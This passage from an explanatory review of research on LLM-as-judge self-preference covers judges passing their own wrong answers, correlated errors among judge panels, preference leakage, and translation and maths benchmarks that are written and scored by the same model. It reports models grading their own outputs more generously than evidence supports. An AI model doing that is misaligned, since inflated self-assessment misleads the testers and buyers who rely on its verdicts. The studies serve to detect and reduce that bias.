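Some findings may also have lost significance because there were too few cases. Qwen2.5-7B still favoured its own wrong maths answers by 9.4 points after the correction, but with only 29 cases the result fell just short of significance.

After the correction, seven of the eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU. Among the Qwen models, the remaining bias grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. This supports part of what Chen, Wei and colleagues found, that some stronger models are more biased towards their own wrong answers. The correction also changes which models look worst. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of harmful self-preference before the correction and the highest after it.

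The substitute has to be wrong on the same question, but its wrong answer may be more or less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the maths, MMLU and code tests using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests, Qwen2.5-32B's difference hardly changed (11.8 points against 11.6), so agreement with the final answer cannot explain it. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9, which suggests that some of its apparent preference for its own text was agreement with the final answer. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family changed the results little overall.

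The benefit of written reasoning is less certain after the correction, and Roytburg and colleagues call its effect inconsistent. With reasoning, the corrected difference was lower for all five judges on MMLU but higher for three of the five on maths, where Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. These comparisons are rough because the numbers of cases with and without reasoning differ widely. Reasoning may mainly make a judge more accurate without removing all of its preference for its own work.

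### Eight current models on medical questions

The models in these experiments are well behind today's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Much as in the image-caption test, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

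All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest difference, 2.94 places. Its win rates imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

Without this control, answer quality can exaggerate or hide a model's self-preference. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top, at about 2.0 on average, so its measured bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer to a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but still ranked it 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

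Poor judgement could explain the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, but not the results of the stronger models. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked Qwen's answers at about 7, so a little guessing would be enough to produce its bias. Guessing would push Opus 5's answers down the list and make it look biased against itself. Even completely random ranking would move GPT-5.6 Sol's answers up by only about 0.2 places.

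However, Ansari and colleagues cannot say how much of the preference is harmful. They had not completed their physicians' review of the answers, so they judged answer quality by other models' assessments. GPT-5.6 Sol might be giving its own answers credit for a real strength that the other seven models miss. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of three places, but only the physicians' rankings could rule it out.

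### Why the score is wrong either way

Even if Roytburg and colleagues are right about most judges, and a judge passes its own errors only because it cannot recognise them, its model's score is still too high. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge passes those answers plus 10 of the 20 wrong ones, the published score is 90. The score is the same whether the judge passes the wrong answers because it favours its own style or because it has the same misconceptions as the model.

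A judge with no self-preference can also give its own model an advantage over rivals. In a hypothetical test, the judge's model and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but not the same 80. The judge marks perfectly on the 80 questions its own model can answer. On the other 20, it guesses and passes half of all answers, regardless of which model produced them.

| Questions | Number | Passes for the judge's model | Passes for the rival |
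|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the judge's model right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the rival right | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Two equally good models end up ten points apart. The baseline would correctly show no self-preference, because on each question the judge treats both models' wrong answers alike. The judge scores higher because all of its own mistakes fall on questions it marks badly, while many of the rival's fall on questions it marks well. The judge also fails to credit the rival for half of the questions that only the rival can answer.

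Real models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The researchers then scored the models against a judge model's own answers, much as when a tester lets a model write the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

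Readers therefore need different information depending on how the result will be used. If a company reports that its model handled 90% of safety questions acceptably, the important figure is how often the judge passes an unacceptable answer, and favouritism hardly matters. If the company reports that its model beat a rival, readers need to know whether the judge made more mistakes in that model's favour over the whole test. Roytburg and colleagues measure only part of that advantage, because they compare wrong answers to the same question.

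A judge may err because it recognises its own text, finds that text predictable or cannot answer the question, and the choice of remedy depends on which. If the judge cannot answer the question, a different model may fail too, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies. They recommend measuring the error for each pair of judge and tested model on questions with known answers, which works whatever the cause.

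## Checklists and outside models as graders

Testers who distrust a judge model usually either replace the overall verdict with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, also called a rubric, or use judge models other than the one under test. Both methods usually reduce self-preference without eliminating it.

### Checklists that a program can verify

A checklist should leave a judge little room for taste, because criteria such as whether an answer contains a comma are objective. Pombal and colleagues tested this in the first study of self-preference in checklist grading. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, answered the same prompts. Each model then graded all the answers, including its own, one criterion at a time.

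A program could check the criteria in two of the three tests. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, a programming test, each criterion was whether the code passes one of 5,685 automatic tests. The researchers therefore knew the correct verdicts without relying on a person or a model. They took the criteria that an answer really failed and calculated how often each judge passed them anyway:

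ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, but on average only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of the others', a ratio of 1.8. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant, and GPT-5 had just 32 failures of its own to judge.

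GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. That figure doesn't reveal the bias because GPT-5's own failures made up less than 2% of all the failures it judged.

A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had a ratio of 6 for its own failures and 9 for GPT-5's, so GPT-5's faulty code misled it more than its own did. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5's verdicts on tests that both it and one other model had failed. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude's. It therefore still favored its own code in a comparison close to the one Roytburg and colleagues recommend. Some of the gap may still be due to difficulty, because one program's error can be easier to spot than another's even when both fail the same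 test.

The researchers also compared ways of grading on IFEval, using only the models with downloadable weights. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they used a checklist. But checklists did no better than asking for a single overall score, so the advantage seems to come from grading each answer separately. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

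### How far medical scores move

The third test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgement, so no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with the reference scores and adjusted for how strict the judge was overall.

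GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. The two larger Gemma models gave themselves slightly too few. GPT-5's extra points would not have changed its rank, since its reference score was 71 and the next model's was 63. But the five models behind it were within six points of one another, so a similar increase could have moved one of them several places.

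These figures probably understate the bias, because the reference panel included a model from every judge's family. When the researchers removed the OpenAI model from the panel, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 (no self-preference) to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Self-preference was strongest for criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health. Grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of an over-generous verdict about 6.5 times as much for communication criteria as for criteria with no theme, and about twice as much for emergency referrals and for global health. The communication estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 38. When a criterion deducted points for a fault, judges were also slightly more likely to overlook that fault in their own answers.

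HealthBench separately labels criteria by what they measure, and judges showed no extra self-preference on those labelled "communication quality". The data are therefore weak evidence that judges are lenient about their own tone.

### What a panel of five achieved

Pombal and colleagues also had five judges vote on each criterion: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and the largest Gemma and Qwen models. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude's. On IFEval, it produced no statistically clear reduction for any of the five.

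GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so its faulty code could pass only if at least two other judges accepted it. The remaining ratio of 4.2 therefore can't come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. The researchers found direct evidence that the judges share errors. On criteria that all twelve models had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail", the judges passed the same failures more often than chance would predict.

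Dropping the criteria that judges disagreed on most also reduced self-preference on IFEval, but doing this may remove the hardest parts of the test.

### Estimating bias without human labels

Most open-ended questions have no program that can check their answers, and human labels are expensive. Two methods from 2026 use other models' judgements instead.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The bias is a difference between two rates:

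bias = (rate of choosing its own answer in both orders) − (rate of choosing a pre-selected answer in both orders when other models wrote both)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so it favoured other models' answers by 22.9 points. Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the twenty had trouble picking the better answer even when the gap in quality was large, so their bias figures mean little. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers and five favoured others'.

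Scoring the answers automatically cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. When three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on a respectable 79.8% of pairs. Most of the pairs were deliberately close calls.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't reliably remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline counts every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the pre-selected one, so a preference for length cancels out within the baseline, which then reflects only how consistent the judge is when the order changes. A judge that tends to pick long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

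To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. Across four strongly biased models, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the average drop for the other three was less than 20%.

The second method, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, adjusts the judges' ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers and themselves. They ranked the models with Elo, a rating system from chess:

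new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, normally fixed at 32, sets how much one comparison counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network takes as input how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. They trained it without human labels, by pulling every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

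Before the adjustment, the judges rated themselves from 21% lower to 56% higher than the other judges did on average. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But a plain average of the ten judges' original ratings reached 0.89, so a tester who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them.

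When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, with a 66.2% smaller spread, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, worse than with no adjustment. The researchers call this a "false consensus". Without human labels, a tester would have seen only the closer agreement and mistaken the worse version for the better one.

### Is another company's model independent?

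Both methods depend on models from different companies making different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Nine judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. Like Cohen's kappa, their similarity measure corrects for how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Without that correction, two models would look alike just because both are usually right.

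Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% to Llama's 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's received higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with remaining correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. The control for accuracy is also imperfect because it comes from multiple-choice answers, while the judges marked free text.

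Whether two models come from the same company is a weak predictor of whether they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a second leaderboard, where two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Among 71 models on the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 5.5 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

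Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Replacing a weak outside judge with a strong one may therefore make grading more accurate but also make the judge's remaining mistakes more like those of the tested model.

### Judges related through training data

Models can also be related in ways outsiders can't see. Developers often train a model on text written by another company's model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether a judge favours a model trained on text the judge wrote. They call this bias "preference leakage". It can arise when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same, when one derives from the other, or when both belong to one family.

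GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained student models on each set of answers, using separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The three large models judged the students against one another.

The score measures how far each judge raises its own student's win rate above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above it. The final score averages this excess across the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard, it was 28.7% with the Mistral students and 37.1% with the Qwen students. The bias increased with the share of model-written text in the training data.

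For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero on both tests. The score only compares the two judges with each other, so this may mean either that neither judge favoured its student or that the two had similar preferences.

Preference leakage is hard to rule out because most developers do not disclose their training data. A buyer can see that the judge and the tested model come from different companies, but not whether one was trained on the other's output.

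### What three judges are worth

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 answers, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, they will rarely all be wrong about the same answer. Now suppose all three are wrong about the same 10 answers, perhaps because those answers contain a common misconception, and their other errors are independent.

| Out of 100 answers | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared |
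|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| All three agree | 52.0 | 73.3 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 0.8 | 10.1 |

When judges share errors, the panel still beats a single judge, but by less. Unanimous verdicts lose much more of their reliability. About 14% of them are wrong, compared with about 1.5% when errors are independent, so a unanimous verdict is no safer than an ordinary majority. The correlation between two judges' errors in this case is 0.44, so by the formula for correlated measurements, the three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6, independent judges.

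Real panels can be at least as dependent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

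Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Even so, on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models together provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that neither model family nor prompt style was enough to explain the errors their judges shared.

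The best judge in Kohli's panel scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel's 72.0%. On a second set of sentences, a different judge did best and beat the panel by 6.5 points. The gap was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among fifteen models was correct on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

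These comparisons slightly understate the value of panels, because a tester needs an answer key to know which judge is best. Kohli's panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. Using a panel would also make it harder for a company to pick the one judge that favors its model.

Among more sophisticated ways of combining votes, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and nine truly independent judges, even when it could use some of the correct answers. Some human checking therefore seems unavoidable. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when judges are no more capable than the model they grade, correcting for bias can at most halve the number of answers with known verdicts that a tester needs.

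## A translation test written and scored by one model

In the experiments described so far, models graded answers to questions that mostly came from people or existing tests. When a model also writes the questions, that can tilt the results in its favor too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, tried to measure the effects of writing and grading separately. Four of the five researchers worked at Google and the fifth at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

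### Three tests, three winners

The researchers chose languages with little text online, because good human-written tests are hardest to obtain for them. For each language, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts on random topics and in random styles, such as a humorous text about renewable energy. By default, each model also wrote its own English translation of each of its texts. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored the translations from 1 to 6 without using its own version as a reference. The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks and averaged the ranks.

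These are the average ranks for translation from Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Every model came first on its own test, by a margin too large to be chance. Someone choosing a translator for Bemba would pick a different model depending on which model's test they used. The rank numbers are all low because ties were common and tied models shared the better rank.

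The self-bias of a test is then:

self-bias = (model's average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

For Claude this gives:

1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93) / 2 ≈ −0.62

A negative figure means the model favours itself, here by about 0.6 of a place in a ranking of three. The researchers repeated the test with Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, and eleven of the twelve figures were negative. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at 0.005.

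### Separating writing from grading

The researchers isolated the effect of writing the test by having MetricX, Google's automatic translation scorer, grade translations of the model-written texts. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models score translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a standard translation collection. The figures below are averages over the four languages.

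| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Grades only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

All three models had an advantage on texts they had written, even though an outside program did the grading. An independent grader is therefore not enough to make a model-written test fair. Google makes both MetricX and Gemini, but this matters little here because a fixed bias in MetricX toward Gemini would raise Gemini's rank on all three tests, and the subtraction would remove most of it.

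When the models also did the grading, the bias grew for all three, rising almost sixfold for Claude and by about a quarter for GPT. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias add up and amplify each other. The last row of the table makes that less certain, because Gemini and GPT were more biased when they only graded than when they did both jobs. The researchers warn that this row is based on different texts, so it isn't directly comparable. The results show that either job can bias a test, but they don't establish how the two effects combine.

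### Why a model's own texts suit it

One possible reason is that a model asked for a text and its translation together writes a text it already knows how to translate. The researchers tested this by asking for the source text alone. The models then translated their own texts worse, as measured by MetricX. On Bemba, Gemini's error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49, GPT's from 4.76 to 5.33, and Claude's from 3.89 to 4.07.

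However, all three models showed slightly more self-bias, averaged over Bemba and Aymara, when they wrote only the source text than when they also wrote a translation (−0.40 against −0.37 for Gemini, for example). Choosing easy texts may well make a test less demanding, but it does not seem to cause the self-bias.

The researchers' main explanation is that a model has a narrow "dialect" in a language it knows poorly. It repeats the same content and phrasing, and the same model finds that material easier to translate. They measured this with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters two texts share:

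1. Compare one of model A's texts with every text by model B, or with every other text by A itself.
2. Average the five highest chrF scores.
3. Repeat for all of A's texts and average the results.

In both languages, each model's texts were closer to one another than to the other models' texts. In Aymara, a language of the Andes, GPT's texts scored 40.8 against one another and about 33 against the other models'. Across the two languages, the gap averaged 6.8 points for GPT, 4.4 for Gemini and 3.2 for Claude. The bias from writing alone follows the same order, which fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

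Gemini got stuck in repetitive loops in 22.3% of its texts, GPT in 5.8%, and Claude in none. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Its translation of this text ended with a normal phrase about "various other activities".

Xu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their suggestion that a model is better at repairing its own kind of loop. Going by their percentages, Gemini removed the loop from about 12 of its own 89 looping texts, while GPT removed it from about 8 of them and Claude from about 5. GPT did no better than the others on its own 23 looping texts.

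### Keeping the most varied texts

If repetition causes the bias, a tester could reduce it by throwing out the repetitive texts. The researchers took three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: those most like the model's other texts, those least like them, and a random selection. Each model graded the translations of its own texts.

| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
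| 50 most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| 50 at random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| 50 most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The difference in bias between the most repetitive and most varied texts was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT. The random selection is a better baseline for testers because it matches an unfiltered test. Compared with that baseline, filtering removed about a quarter of Gemini's bias and almost none of the others'. Gemini's texts also looped most often, so the filter may have helped mainly by removing broken texts.

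A tester could instead give the model human-written text to start from. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, compared several ways of producing English texts that are hard to translate. Texts the model wrote from scratch scored 0.09 on one measure of variety, compared with 0.33 for ordinary human-written texts. Human-written texts that the model revised step by step to make them harder scored 0.34. The revised texts also sounded more natural than those written from scratch, though less natural than the originals. The researchers did not test whether this revision method reduces self-bias in languages such as Bemba.

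The English texts showed no discernible self-bias, whichever model had written them. This suggests that repetitive texts favour the model that wrote them only if the repetition is peculiar to that model. But the models compared were all Google's, and related models may share habits.

### When the source text is in English

Xu and colleagues also ran their test in the opposite direction, with the models writing in English and translating into Bemba or Aymara. The self-bias nearly disappeared. The figure furthest from zero was −0.145, for Gemini on Bemba, and four of the six were slightly positive.

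The researchers' explanation is that all three models write varied and fairly similar English, so a model gets no special advantage from texts it wrote itself. Claude's English texts scored 36.9 against one another and almost as high against Gemini's and GPT's.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias from grading alone also nearly disappeared in this direction, and people had written the texts in that experiment. Something about judging translations into English must matter too. Each model may have a more distinctive style in English than in Bemba. A model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it may also misread it when grading, and so mark its own mistake as correct.

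Roytburg and colleagues attribute most apparent self-preference to poor judgement, and give translation into a poorly covered language as an example. The results for Bemba and Aymara don't fit, since the bias appeared in translation out of those languages, not into them. The broader argument may still hold if the judges failed to understand the source texts. Xu and colleagues did not check whether a judge was equally lenient towards similar mistakes by other models.

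### Widely spoken languages and weaker models

The best models translate so well between widely spoken languages that a test like this has little left to measure. On Chinese-to-English translation, Gemini gave itself 6.000 out of 6 and each of the others 5.998. All three models still ranked themselves first, but by trivial margins. These small margins are weak evidence that the bias is absent, because the texts were easy and the translations had almost no mistakes for the judges to disagree about.

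Comparisons with human judges show that the bias can persist in such languages. *FiRE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B favoured their own translations from English and Russian into Chinese more than human annotators did. *DiscoX* (2025) tested specialist texts and found that OpenAI's o3 ranked itself first, while experts ranked it third. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not favour itself in those tests, although it had in Xu and colleagues' test.

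A model-written test also seems safe for ranking models much weaker than the model that wrote it. Gemini, GPT and Claude each used their own Bemba test to rank three models with downloadable weights, and every test put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. The tests disagreed most over Qwen3, which ranked about a quarter of a place lower on GPT's test than on the others. Gemini's test did not favour Gemma, although Google makes both models.

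A small company comparing free models could therefore reasonably use a test written by a leading model. But the test would be a poor way to judge whether that model is better than its closest rivals, which is the comparison its developer is most likely to advertise.

### Two peers as the yardstick

The figures for individual models are less reliable than they look, because each depends on comparisons with only two other models. For example, GPT ranked 0.03 places better on its own Bemba test than on Gemini's, and 0.36 places better than on Claude's, which averages to a self-bias of about −0.2.

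The other models' biases also affect the result, because a model that moves itself up a ranking pushes others down. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good. A's test is fair and ties all three for first place. B and C each rank themselves first on their own tests and tie the other two for second.

A's self-bias = 1 − (2 + 2) / 2 = −1

B's self-bias = 1 − (1 + 2) / 2 = −0.5

The only fair test appears to be the most biased, so Claude's −0.550 does not show that Claude favoured itself more than Gemini or GPT did. The overall finding is stronger, because three fair tests of the same ability would be unlikely to each rank their own author first.

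### Newer judges with human-written rules

Newer models have since replaced all three and probably write better Bemba. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests more than 50 models in 30 languages and shows that translation quality closely follows the amount of text in a language online, with a correlation of 0.86. It also shows that the gap between well-covered and poorly covered languages is shrinking as new models come out. If narrow, repetitive writing causes the bias, the bias should shrink too.

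*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest later test of the grading bias. It collects 3,456 human-written examples, in 109 languages, that most leading systems fail to translate correctly. Each comes with rules, also written by people, for what a correct translation must get right. For example, one English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The rule for Czech forbids translating "nurse" as the feminine "sestra", which all the leading systems used.

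The researchers measured self-bias much as Xu and colleagues had, but expressed it as a percentage of the number of models ranked, with positive values indicating self-preference.

| Judge | Gives an overall score | Checks the human-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 27.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.7% | 4.3% |
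| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

Five of the six judges favoured themselves, and the rules cut their average bias from about 17% to 7%. Part of the drop may come from ties. Most translations fail the rules, so most models tie on any given text, which leaves a judge less room to favour itself.

The paper's bias measure suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks itself lower than other judges do, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's average scores. Gemini gave its own translations 95.4 out of 100 and the next-best system 87.5, while all five other judges scored GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini. The bias measure is calculated text by text, so the way it handles ties might explain the contradiction. Gemini's high scores for its own translations may also be partly justified, since human annotators rated it best of the six machine systems they checked.

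The rules help because people wrote them. The share of translations that passed rose from 7.2% to 89.8% when models saw the human rules before translating, but only to 12.9% when they first wrote their own. The models could usually avoid a mistake once someone had pointed it out, but they rarely anticipated it. A model that writes both the test and the grading rules will probably leave out the difficulties it fails to notice.

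A judge can also help its own model without overrating it. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with those of Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini scored its own translations about the same as Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did. But it scored two weaker models' translations 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did, so its lead over those models was much larger when it did the grading. One of the weaker models was also a Gemini model, so the low scores don't reflect a general preference for the Gemini family, and they may have been deserved.

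### Swapping the model that writes the test

The bias from writing alone also appears in newer models on a different task. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations, with a deliberate flaw in one of each pair. The tested models had to identify the worse conversation and the flaw's location and type. GPT-5.5 had been given these answers as instructions for writing the pairs, so scoring needed no judge model.

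GPT-5.5 came second of 21 models on this test and Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set from the same instructions, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 models stayed in nearly the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The second set was much smaller (107 pairs, compared with 652), so exactly how far each model moved is uncertain. But each ranked higher on the set it wrote, even though the conversations were in English, where Xu and colleagues had found almost no bias.

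Several other groups changed the generator model and found little or no advantage for the model that wrote the test. In *UniCode* (2025), six models' scores on coding problems written by o4-mini had a correlation of 0.984 with their scores on problems written by DeepSeek-R1. *DevBench* (2026) used programming tasks from three generators, and the model rankings on the three sets of tasks had correlations of at least 0.91.

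High correlations like these can hide self-bias because, over many models, they mostly reflect those that had no part in writing the test. Tang and colleagues' two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, even though one test-writing model moved five places and the other eight. A tester who wants to detect self-bias has to look at the test-writing model's own score.

Some papers have compared tests written by different models. On the psychiatric questions in *MentalBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B scored slightly lower on their own questions than on the other models'. All three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored highest on Gemini's questions, so those were probably just easier. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can spot anomalies in a text. It compared tests written by four model families, and in no case did the top scorer come from the family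 that wrote the test. When *RoleConflictBench* (2025) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer of its social dilemmas, Gemini came out ahead on both versions.

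## Maths and knowledge tests with a model-written answer key

A model that wrote the answer key for a multiple-choice maths test can earn marks by repeating its own mistakes. It can favour itself in this way even when a program marks the answers, without the judge that translations need.

In SILENCER, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model gains on a test when it wrote both the questions and the answer key. On tests with a key, this self-bias comes mainly from wrong answers in the key. Xu and colleagues found that self-bias also appears in open-ended chat tasks, which have no key.

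### Seven models take one another's tests

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote a maths test modelled on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a knowledge test modelled on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The tests had 50 multiple-choice questions for each subtopic, such as algebra. All seven models then took every model-written test and the human-written originals.

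Some tests were harder than others, so the researchers compared relative scores:

relative score = (model's accuracy) / (average accuracy of the reference models on the same test)

self-bias = (relative score on the test the model wrote) − (relative score on the human-written test)

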